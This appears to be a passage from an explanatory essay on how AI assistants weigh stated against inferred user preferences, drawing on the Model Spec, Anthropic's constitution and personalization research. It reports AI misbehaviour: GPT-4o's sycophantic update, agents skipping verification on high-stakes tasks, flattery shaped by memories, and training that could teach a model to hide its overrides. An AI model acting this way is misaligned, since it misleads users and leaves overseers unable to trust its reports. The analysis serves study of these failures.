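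Sometimes the models made the decision for the user. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or fly with small children. Without a preference in memory, the models almost always set out the considerations on each side. With the saved preference for short answers, Gemini simply picked an option in 38% of its answers and DeepSeek in 33%, but GPT-6 Luna in only 3%.

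*Remembered as Brief* doesn't show that these gaps lead people to make worse decisions. When a language model played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the assistant had in memory. The simulated user could fill gaps from its own knowledge, unlike someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide. Experts also need to check the list of critical points, since language models wrote and checked it and the only human reviewer was not a specialist.

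### Better off by whose judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defends influencing even competent adults' choices if the influence makes them better off "as judged by themselves" and is easy to avoid. Under this test, a cafeteria may put fruit at the front if its customers want to eat better, but it has to leave the cake within reach.

By this standard, age estimation treats adults badly when it mistakes them for minors. Few would consider themselves better off in the teen version, and photographing a passport is not an easy way to opt out. The standard is harder to apply to teenagers. A 15-year-old may resent the limits now and approve of them at 25, and *Nudge* doesn't settle which judgement should count.

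OpenAI could ask people some time after a routing switch whether they were glad of it. Its main published evidence is *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. That is good evidence that the responses improved in the experts' judgement, but users might disagree, and the figure concerns retraining, not switching.

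The economist Robert Sugden objects to Thaler and Sunstein's test of whether a choice leaves people better off by their own judgement. A customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. To say which choice is better for the customer, Thaler and Sunstein have to imagine what this person would choose with full information, complete attention and perfect self-control. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, Sugden argued that this assumes a rational person inside the real one, with consistent preferences that mistakes distort. But wanting cake on seeing cake isn't an error of reasoning. Without any errors, the customer may still want cake in one arrangement and fruit in the other, in which case there is no truer preference to find. Sugden would instead judge arrangements by whether people have the opportunity to get what they want, even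 if what they want changes.

Sunstein replied in 2018 that many nudges don't require this kind of reconstruction. A satnav shows drivers how to reach a place they have already chosen, and they can ignore it. He accepted that other cases are harder, because the nudge can shape what people later say they prefer.

Sugden's objection applies most strongly to routing. Someone may want GPT-4o's warmth when they are upset and a more cautious model when they are calm, and OpenAI cannot establish that the calm preference is the real one. OpenAI would do better to justify a switch by citing the danger to the user's life than by claiming to know what they truly want. The objection barely applies to estimating age itself, because a person's age is a fact that a company can get right or wrong. It does apply to the homework feature if OpenAI defends it by saying a teenager who asks for an answer really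 wants to learn the method.

The generator warning works like Sunstein's satnav. The user already wants to avoid poisoning, and the warning leaves the decision with them, as Mill recommended for the risky bridge. The case is harder when a user has read and understood the warning and asks never to see it again. Repeating it in every later answer about the generator would be a very mild form of hard paternalism. Mill's argument would support respecting this user's choice only if the risk were theirs alone, but carbon monoxide would also reach anyone else asleep in the house.

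## What published rules for assistants say

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave, including when a model may depart from what a user has asked for. Microsoft and Google have published advice for people who design AI products. None of these texts guarantees how an assistant will behave. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" its document, the Model Spec, and how closely a model follows it depends on the model's training.

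### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024 and its latest version on 29 October 2026. The Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" according to where they come from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. In the version of October 2025, the levels were:

| Level | Source | What can override it |
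|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | The company that built the app | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the app | Any of the above |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, and hints from context or the user's history |

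Tool outputs and the model's own earlier replies have no authority, so a run of French replies shouldn't override a user's instruction to translate into Russian. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, however, it eventually did, even with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, inferred preferences can change only the guidelines, such as those on tone. A user can change user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". ChatGPT may infer from someone's messages that they like informal answers, but it shouldn't infer from their politics that they want a different account of the facts.

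When two instructions at the same level of authority conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. It can also make the earlier one irrelevant by changing the context. If a model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells it to assume the earlier context still matters, taking into account how much time has passed.

Recency alone would be a poor rule for the Tokyo account, because the Japanese searches are more recent than the English setting. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, summarized the order within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. Under that order, the English setting takes priority however old it is. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article for IT professionals, preferences a model infers from context likewise may never override explicit instructions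 at the same or a higher level under the current version. In the decision rule described earlier, this means making *k*, the penalty for acting against an explicit choice, so large that overriding is never the best option.

### Intent, memory and money in the Model Spec

The ban on overriding leaves room for interpretation because OpenAI also tells its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. An instruction that the user probably gave by mistake doesn't apply. The cook who asks for an oven at 350 °C has probably made such a mistake, and the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

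A model could abuse this by claiming that every override reflects what the user intended. The October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that risk, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI thus lets models consider what people would want on reflection, but only as a reason to raise a concern with the user. Sugden distrusts this kind of reconstructed preference.

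Under the guidance, models should also avoid trivial questions by assuming that people want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, unless there is evidence otherwise. This assumption is riskier for unusual users.

The October 2026 version added a section called "Consider context carefully", about information from earlier conversations, memory, files and tools. KIberblick describes several of its rules:

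- A model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience.
- A request made in one situation should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded.
- If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.
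- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately.

OpenAI also doesn't want users to ever have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. That standard is hard to meet, since the models in *Personalized Reasoning* solved fewer problems when they had the user's preferences than when they ignored them.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. One is the example about changed bank details, which are a familiar sign of fraud that any careful assistant would check. A bill 30% higher than usual would be a harder example.

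The Spec also forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In one example, a user on the free plan says money is tight and asks about upgrading, and the model should reply that the free plan may still serve them well. OpenAI describes a broader commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

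OpenAI has to decide which time is "non-beneficial", and the two-selves model shows that session length can't determine this. The commitment also covers only the model's answers. OpenAI describes custom instructions and memory as product features outside the Spec, so a company could keep the commitment and still design a menu that resets itself.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, its family of models, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision widened the difference. Anthropic doesn't rank stated preferences above inferred ones in a list. It asks Claude to attend to five things when someone gives it a task:

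| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from |
| Final goals | Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices |
| Unstated standards | A programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language |
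| Autonomy | Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then do it their way |
| Wellbeing | A user who fears being fired if the code fails may be under stress, and Claude can consider whether to address it |

Anthropic tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user asks for a synonym for "happy", offering only one may be too literal. Rewriting an essay's argument when the user asked for help with its flow is too liberal. Anthropic also tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

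In the example about bugs, Claude can act on an inferred goal without overriding the user's request. It fixes the bug the user asked about and points out the others, but leaves those alone unless the user wants them fixed too.

A user's wellbeing and autonomy can conflict, and Anthropic leaves Claude to balance them. Suppose a user who has mentioned sleeping badly asks for help with a work plan that starts at 5 a.m. every day. Claude could respect both by raising the sleep problem once and then writing the plan. But a version of Claude that gave more weight to wellbeing might keep bringing it up, and Anthropic gives no ranking of the two that the user could cite in a complaint.

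Anthropic also rejects engagement as a goal and wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard is easier to apply when people have said whether they want to learn, because Claude then doesn't have to guess what they would endorse.

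### Advice for product designers

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld, Horvitz (who designed LookOut) and others, contains 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested against 20 existing products. Several concern inference. A system should use the user's current task and surroundings to decide when to act and what to show, follow the social norms its users expect, and learn from their behaviour. When it is unsure of someone's goal, it should ask or do less, as LookOut did when it displayed a whole week.

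Other guidelines protect the user's control. The system should make its mistakes easy to correct, adapt cautiously, tell people when its behaviour changes and offer settings for what it monitors and how it behaves. The guidelines are not ranked, so a designer who learns from a month of Japanese searches and one who obeys the English setting can each cite a guideline in support.

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a rating, from implicit feedback, such as a log of what people clicked. It advises designers to let people edit or reset the preferences a system has learned, because tastes change. It also describes "context errors", in which a system works as designed but makes a wrong assumption about the user. For example, a user might reject every dinner a recipe app suggests in the evening because they work nights and want breakfast.

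In that example, the user hadn't asked for dinner recipes. The app guessed from the time of day that they wanted them, and the rejections are evidence against that guess. The Guidebook's advice therefore works best for correcting defaults, and helps less when behaviour conflicts with something the user chose.

### Two accounts under four texts

Besides the Tokyo user, a second useful test case is the commuter who typed "keep it short, I'm on my phone" and later got a four-line answer about a tenancy agreement.

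| Text | English setting in Tokyo | Saved note "prefers short answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Keep English, if the setting reaches the model as an instruction | Don't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference |
| Anthropic's constitution | Probably keep English, and ask if the user's wishes are unclear | Explain the agreement properly, since the user wants to understand it |
| Microsoft's guidelines | Offer a clear language control, and ask or do less when unsure | Make the short answer easy to correct and the note easy to change |
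| Google's Guidebook | Let the user edit what the system has learned | Treat the short answer as a possible context error |

The condition in the first row matters because, under the OpenAI text, each instruction has the authority of the message that carries it. If the app passes "answer in English" in a developer message, the model could treat it as more authoritative than a typed request for Japanese. If the app doesn't pass the setting, the model has only the Tokyo connection to go on. How much the user's choice of English counts therefore depends on the product's code.

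Anthropic's published rules include an example close to the Tokyo case. A company tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user then writes in French. Claude should consider whether the company cared about English or only about formality. If it can't tell, it may answer formally in both languages. The Tokyo user has given the assistant less reason to answer in two languages, because the Japanese searches were not messages to the assistant.

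In the commuter's case, OpenAI's rule would prevent the mistake when the note is saved. If the note already exists and no longer mentions the phone, the model writing the reply can't identify the note as coming from a single journey. Claude would have to notice that four lines are too few to explain a tenancy agreement, which depends on its judgement at the time. The assistant's answer or its handling of the note would be wrong under all four texts, which differ mainly in the stage at which they address the mistake.

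The published rules give little guidance on device signals. Their general warnings about context apply to a user's phone model, but they don't settle whether an assistant may infer a budget from it. OpenAI's ban on seeking revenue wouldn't necessarily protect an Orbitz customer, because it concerns the providers of language models. A travel company that builds its assistant on OpenAI's model is a developer, and OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude". In OpenAI's own example, a shop's assistant may steer customers back to the shop's products. Anthropic lets companies restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests, and showing Mac owners expensive hotels first probably doesn't go that far.

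The published rules are also vague about old settings that conflict with recent behaviour. OpenAI specifies which takes precedence and tells its models to consider whether context is out of date, but a model must still decide when a setting is old enough to check.

### The elements of a complete rule

A rule would have to answer seven questions before an engineer could implement it and a user could rely on it. The published rules answer some of them.

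| Element | Question | Closest published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Which wins, the statement or the inference? | OpenAI: the explicit instruction, at the same level or a higher one |
| Scope | Which situations does a statement cover? | OpenAI: a one-off request is not a lasting preference |
| Permitted signals | What may the assistant use, and for what purpose? | OpenAI: nothing merely because it is available |
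| Evidence threshold | How much evidence justifies a question or a change? | Microsoft: ask or do less when unsure |
| Notice | When must the assistant tell the user? | Microsoft: when its behaviour changes |
| Reversal | How does the user undo the result? | Microsoft and Google: by an easy correction, edit or reset |
| Expiry | When should the assistant check an old preference? | Google: let people edit preferences, because tastes change |

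Rules that list the signals an assistant may use should also say what it may use them for. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user has told the assistant that she is pregnant. The assistant may use this when it answers her privately, but it must not reveal it in a draft message to her colleagues.

The evidence threshold is the hardest part to write. The decision rule expresses it as a probability that the preference no longer holds, but a user can't check a model's private estimate, which may be far too confident. A rule based on events the user can see is cruder but easier to check.

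### A sample clause and a hard case

A clause covering all seven elements might read:

> A preference the user has stated takes priority over one the assistant has inferred. It applies to the kind of task for which the user stated it, and the assistant saves the user's words, the task and the date. The assistant may use location, device and past behaviour only to fill in what the user has left open. If the user acts against a stated preference within the assistant on three separate days, the assistant asks once whether it still holds. The assistant also asks this after 12 months. When the assistant sets a saved preference aside because it does not fit the task, it tells the user in the same reply, and the user can reverse this with one tap.

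The assistant can use the date of the setting to tell apart two users whom the Tokyo signals did not distinguish. It keeps English without asking if the user chose it last week, but if the user chose it years ago, it asks once and the user can switch to Japanese. It ignores the searches because they took place outside the assistant and don't concern the language of its replies. The drawback is that the clause stops the assistant from asking anyone whose setting is less than a year old, even where asking was the better choice under the decision rule.

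*The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memory of earlier sessions. When users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents later skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks, both coding and everyday ones.

Suppose a user who is renaming test files tells the assistant, "Stop asking me to confirm, just do it," and a week later asks it to delete old customer records. The clause limits the preference to the same kind of task, but an assistant could classify both tasks as data cleanup and delete the records without asking for confirmation.

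The decision rule shows what has gone wrong. The request raised the user's loss from being asked to, say, 5. If there is a 2% chance that the assistant has misunderstood which files to rename, and a bad renaming costs 10, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.2, so it shouldn't ask. Give the deletion the same 2% chance of a misunderstanding and a loss of 1,000, and the expected loss is 20. The assistant should ask, even though the user dislikes questions as much as before. The clause needs another sentence:

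> Permission to act without asking covers only actions that are as easy to undo as the ones the user was approving, unless the user names the riskier action.

The assistant now has to ask before deleting the records. A user who wants no questions can say "and don't ask before deleting records either". This fits the current Model Spec. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

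The added sentence will fail if the assistant saves only "skip confirmations", because the assistant then has nothing to compare the deletion with. Lampinen found that agents overgeneralized both when they wrote memories and when they acted on them, so the clause's requirement to keep the user's words and the task is necessary. An assistant can also misjudge how easily someone can undo an action. For example, it could rename 40,000 files on a shared drive and restore the names an hour later, but colleagues would have had broken links in the meantime.

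The clause would not restrict the use of some memories. In the same study, memories from conversations in which users sought emotional support made agents more flattering when they later judged mathematical work, arguments and poems. Those users had stated no preference about criticism of their mathematics, and the clause allows an assistant to fill in what users leave open. A fuller rule would also have to limit where inferred preferences apply.

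### Fixed rules and judgement

OpenAI favours written rules partly for accountability, so that people can form accurate expectations of a model and point to the text when its behaviour surprises them. It also argues that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, and that greater intelligence doesn't settle how to trade off competing values. But it accepts that rules can't cover everything. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, it asks models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation.

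Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to rules, because rules don't cover every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It favours firm rules where mistakes would do severe harm, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

Precedence between stated and inferred preferences is a good candidate for a fixed rule by Anthropic's criteria. *PairPref* showed that models are unreliable judges of when a preference applies, and companies have a financial reason to conclude that users want the profitable option. People can also work around a fixed rule's mistakes. If an assistant always obeys the language setting, a user in Tokyo who wants Japanese can change the setting once. If the assistant decides in each conversation, the user can't predict the result,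 and people often overlook an assistant's mistakes even when their requirements are on the screen.

The scope of a preference is hard to fix in advance, because no list could cover every circumstance that makes the preference unsuitable. A designer could set rules for precedence and reversal and leave the model to judge whether a preference applies, provided that it tells the user when it decides one doesn't.

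OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically, and users could learn to skip notices in the same way. The sample clause would require a notice even when the assistant leaves the jokes out of a letter to a court. A better version would not require one for style choices that the user can see at a glance, but would still require one for anything that changes what the user pays, sends or deletes.

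## Training assistants to defer in the right cases

A written rule about stated preferences has little effect unless training teaches the model to follow it. The model learns how much weight to give a user's statement from which answers scored well when the statement conflicted with other evidence. What it learns therefore depends on who scored the answers and what they could see.

### Ratings

In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same message. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the company then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. If the two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

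In an invented example, raters usually prefer a long answer to a short one in 70% of comparisons, but prefer the short one in 90% of comparisons where the user has asked for brevity. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns to score the long answer 0.85 points higher in general and 2.2 points lower after such a request, so the request shifts the difference by about 3 points. If the request is in a settings menu that neither the raters nor the reward model can see, it has no effect on the scores, and the assistant learns to write long answers for everyone. The general bias toward length is realistic, since participants in the PRISM dataset scored longer answers higher.

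Raters can also teach an assistant to override what users ask for. For example, a user who always travels at 8 a.m. might ask for the 6 a.m. train because of an early meeting. If the user hasn't mentioned the meeting, a rater who sees the habit may find it thoughtful of the assistant to book the 8 a.m. train instead.

Companies often use language models as raters because human judgements are slow and expensive. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a blog post about the study by Zhang and colleagues, reports that people judged personalized answers no better than generic ones, while language models rated the personalized answers highly. The models also treated two to three times too many facts about the user as relevant. An assistant trained on their ratings could learn to bring up facts it remembers about the user even when they don't help.

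Training on human ratings can make assistants more restrained in using personal memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer that used personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. The share preferring the answer with memories rose to 43.3% when the prompt encouraged cautious use of memory and fell to 34.6% when it encouraged aggressive use.

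### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up comes from the person who made the request, so it doesn't rely on raters who don't know the user's situation. But it is a reaction to a whole answer at one moment and, as Cruz and colleagues note of ratings, likes and clicks, it records what someone chose but not why.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

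OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It did not publish how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show that the ratings alone were responsible.

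Sycophancy often conflicts with what a user has asked for, even though it can look like deference. Someone might save the instruction "be blunt about my writing", then press thumbs-up when the assistant praises a weak chapter. Training on that reaction teaches the assistant to put praise ahead of the instruction. Under the two-selves model, feeds have the same problem because the platform optimizes for the user's impulsive self.

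Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also reward silent overrides. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people whose assistant asked no questions noticed the specific problem in only half of the faulty answers. If users notice silent wrong overrides at the same rate, and press thumbs-down whenever they notice one, a silent assistant gets a thumbs-down for half of its wrong overrides, while an assistant that announces them gets one for all of them. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant not to announce its overrides.

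### Written rules as a training signal

Companies can also use a written rule to produce the scores. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

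This method can directly teach an assistant which preferences take priority. If the rule puts explicit instructions first, an answer written in Japanese because of the user's month of Japanese searches loses points when the language setting is English, even if a rater might have liked it.

It is harder to teach an assistant when a saved preference applies, because a grader may reward only what is easy to check. If the rule is "follow saved preferences", the grader would give full marks to the four-line answer about a tenancy agreement. Adding "when they fit the situation" might lead it to accept almost any excuse for ignoring a preference. The grader needs the user's original words and the circumstances in which they said them, but a note like "prefers short answers" contains neither.

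### Models that judge correctly and then answer badly

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigated why models apply unsuitable preferences. It used two of the benchmarks described earlier, BenchPreS (which includes the letter to the court) and RPEval (which includes the request for sleep audio). The correct label for each saved preference was either "Apply" or "Suppress". One version of RPEval included stated preferences, while another included only past conversations that implied them.

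Four open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, did three tasks: labelling the preferences without answering the request, answering without labelling, and doing both in one reply, starting with the labels. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how far it reflected preferences it should have left out. The table shows the results on BenchPreS.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly, labels only | Leakage, answer only | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly, labels then answer | Leakage, labels then answer |
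|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.33 | 19% | 8.62 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.04 | 66% | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 77% | 3.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.44 | 90% | 1.83 |

Gemma labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly when it only had to judge them, but its answers scored 9.44 out of 10 for leaking them. *PairPref* found a similar gap between picking a suitable reply and writing one.

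Jang and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might lose the information about whether a preference applies, make the wrong decision, or make the right decision and then fail to follow it.

Probes trained to read the correct label from the models' internal states worked well even when the models had to write an answer, so the information was still there. When the models wrote labels before answering, cases where the answer followed a wrong label outnumbered cases where it ignored a correct one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The main problem was therefore choosing the right label. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was 8.04 with little reasoning and 8.06 with a lot.

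### The decision score

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Jang and colleagues read these probabilities at the point where the model was about to write a label, and calculated a decision score for each preference:

*s* = log *p*(Apply) − log *p*(Suppress)

A score of 0 means the model gives the two labels equal probability. Between these two labels, the probability of "Apply" is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 2 corresponds to 88% and a score of −2 to 12%.

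The researchers compared three prompts. One asked only for labels, another asked for labels followed by the fixed sentence "Task completed.", and another asked for labels followed by a personalized answer. They measured the scores before the model had written any of the answer, so only the instruction to write one could affect them. They then calculated two quantities:

- The shift is the change in the average score, calculated separately for suitable and unsuitable preferences and then averaged. A positive shift means that the model is readier to apply everything.
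- The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable preference has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuitable one, with ties counted as half. It measures how well the model distinguishes the two.

Telling the models to write an answer moved their scores towards "Apply" in all 12 combinations, by 1.26 to 5.17 on BenchPreS and 0.30 to 1.45 on RPEval. Telling them to write a fixed sentence moved the scores towards "Apply" by at most 0.19, and sometimes moved them away from it. The AUC barely changed, and the change was within the margin for noise in all but one case. The models could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but they had become too ready to apply both.

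The shift doesn't seem to come from the wording of the prompt or from one wrong label leading to the next. It persisted when the researchers removed the words "Apply" and "Suppress" from the instruction for writing the answer, and when they replaced the model's earlier labels with the correct ones.

### Subtracting one constant

If the instruction adds about the same amount to every score, subtracting that amount should restore the original decisions. Suppose a model gives a user's preference for jokes a score of −2 when judging whether to apply it in a letter to a court. The instruction to write the letter adds 2.44, the average shift for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral on BenchPreS. This raises the score to 0.44 and the probability of "Apply" from 12% to 61%, so the model includes the jokes. Subtracting 2.44 returns the score to −2, and the model leaves them out. A suitable preference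 that started at 3 would rise to 5.44 and return to 3, so the model would still apply it.

Jang and colleagues used a fifth of the items to estimate a constant for each model and dataset. They subtracted this constant from each score before the model chose a label, then let the model write its answer. The table shows how often the models labelled unsuitable preferences correctly on BenchPreS. The starting figures come from this test and differ slightly from those in the previous table.

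| Model | Shift towards "Apply" | Correct before subtracting | Correct after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.03 | 15% | 71% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.44 | 62% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.26 | 80% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.17 | 86% | 95% |

The gains were smaller on RPEval. In the version with stated preferences, leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and stayed at 4.68 for Gemma. The models' accuracy in labelling suitable preferences fell by at most five percentage points, but their answers fulfilled these preferences as well as before or a little better.

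The correction requires access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It requires labelled examples for each new model and kind of task, and there is no evidence that one constant would work for all of an assistant's users. It also can't help when a model scores an unsuitable preference higher than a suitable one, because subtracting the same number from both leaves their order unchanged.

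The constant restores the threshold that the model uses when it only judges, which may not be the best threshold for the user. Suppose applying an unsuitable preference causes a loss of *x* and leaving out a suitable one causes a loss of *y*. If the scores reflect true probabilities, the assistant should apply a preference only when *s* is above log(*x*/*y*). If a joke in a court letter is 20 times as bad as a missing joke in a chat, the threshold is about 3 instead of 0.

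A simpler remedy is to have the model label the preferences in one call, then answer in a second call that includes those labels. This doesn't require access to internal scores. On BenchPreS, it reduced leakage from above 9 for every model to between 1.06 and 3.32. It worked less well for implied preferences, where leakage stayed between 4.93 and 6.22. For the two Ministral models, this was worse than writing the labels and the answer together.

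*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) supports choosing the values that matter to a question as a separate step before applying them. In tests on 1,501 situations in which a person's values conflict, using 152 value profiles sampled from a national survey, this worked better than putting the person's whole profile in the prompt.

### Training on preferences that always apply

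Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the model itself, unlike the two remedies tested by Jang and colleagues. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of preferences and requests, with each preference expressed in three ways. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Most of the models tested followed users' preferences less than 10% of the time after ten exchanges about other subjects.

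The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. They trained it on its own answers to prompts that reminded it of the user's preference, so that it would learn to write such answers without the reminder. On the unseen topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original model did with any of the prompting or retrieval methods tested. The training conversations had at most ten unrelated exchanges between the preference and the request, but the training also helped in conversations with 70 such exchanges.

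But the preference applies to every request in PrefEval, and a generic answer would probably violate it. A model could do well by applying every preference it had seen. If the user who dislikes jazz asked what their saxophonist sister should see in New Orleans, nothing in this training would discourage the model from leaving out the jazz clubs. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such cases, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

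### Learning when a preference applies

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the right preference to apply depends on the context. One fictional researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, but welcomes computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The user never states these preferences as rules, but reveals them through feedback on the assistant's drafts over eight earlier conversations.

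The benchmark has 756 such histories, split equally into three groups. In the first, the relevant preference is consistent. In the second, the user has the opposite preference in another context. In the third, the user used to have the opposite preference in the same context. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 65% of the details of the right preference, and only 49% of the details it gave were correct. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

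Finding the right preference was much harder for the models than writing an answer that followed it. When the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, the models' combined scores for accuracy and completeness rose by roughly 20 to 30 points. When they supplied the preference itself, Claude's score for following it rose from 7.16 to 9.63 out of 10.

Most models did best when preferences had changed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to rely on the most recent conversations, which usually contained the new preference. A company that trained only on histories in which preferences changed could teach its assistant to always follow the latest evidence. The assistant would then mistake a single exception for a change of mind.

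*CUPID* tests whether models can learn preferences that vary by context, but it doesn't show that training improves this skill. Kim and colleagues released a larger, unchecked set of conversations that others could use for training. The only model they trained themselves grades answers to the benchmark.

### Training the memory instead of the assistant

*HabitusMem* leaves the assistant unchanged and trains a separate model to write the assistant's memory. This model reads the user's history and current request, then produces records with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status shows whether a preference is active, replaced by a newer one or withdrawn. A record of an order for oat milk can therefore have the scope "this delivery only".

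The writer learned from four kinds of examples:

1. Writing records from a raw history and a request.
2. Updating existing records when new conversations arrive.
3. Selecting the records that matter for a question.
4. Selecting the records that matter for an action, including exact details such as sizes and addresses.

On 5,000 multiple-choice questions, the assistant built on Qwen was right 53.7% of the time with these records, compared with 48.9% for the best of five other memory systems. It was right 56.9% of the time with the full history, which was about 60 times as long as the records. Much of the gain came from learning to write records for the current request. When the researchers trained the writer to produce plain notes without the fields for evidence, scope and status, accuracy was still 52.4%.

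Small controlled tests show the fields' effect more clearly. In one, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, and asked about a situation without the partner. The Qwen assistant answered all ten questions correctly with the full records and seven with plain notes. But the DeepSeek assistant answered only two correctly with the full records, even though the scope was correct in every record. As with the withdrawn preferences described earlier, a correct record was not enough, so the assistant that reads the memory needs training too.

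### A preference in the prompt or a different model

A company can sometimes give people answers that suit them better without retraining a model. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Zervas (2026) compared ways of matching answers to users, including a router that picks among answers several models have already written. A router that used only the request had a predicted win rate of 54% against the single model with the best average. The predicted win rate was 65% when the router also used the person's preferences.

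Stating those preferences in the single model's prompt worked about as well as personalized routing, and combining the two worked better than either alone. For a company that wants to respect stated preferences, the prompt has the advantage that users can read and correct it, while a router's estimate of their taste is usually hidden.

These win rates depend on Zervas's estimates of what each user likes, and such estimates are hard to make from ratings. The PRISM analysis found that personal information barely improved predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found no reliable benefit from fitting user-specific terms on PRISM and another set of real ratings, although its method did recover artificial preferences planted in the PRISM data. Fitting a reward to each user is therefore a doubtful substitute for letting people say what they want.

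### A training set for deference and revision

A training set that covered both errors would need three features that these methods mostly lack.

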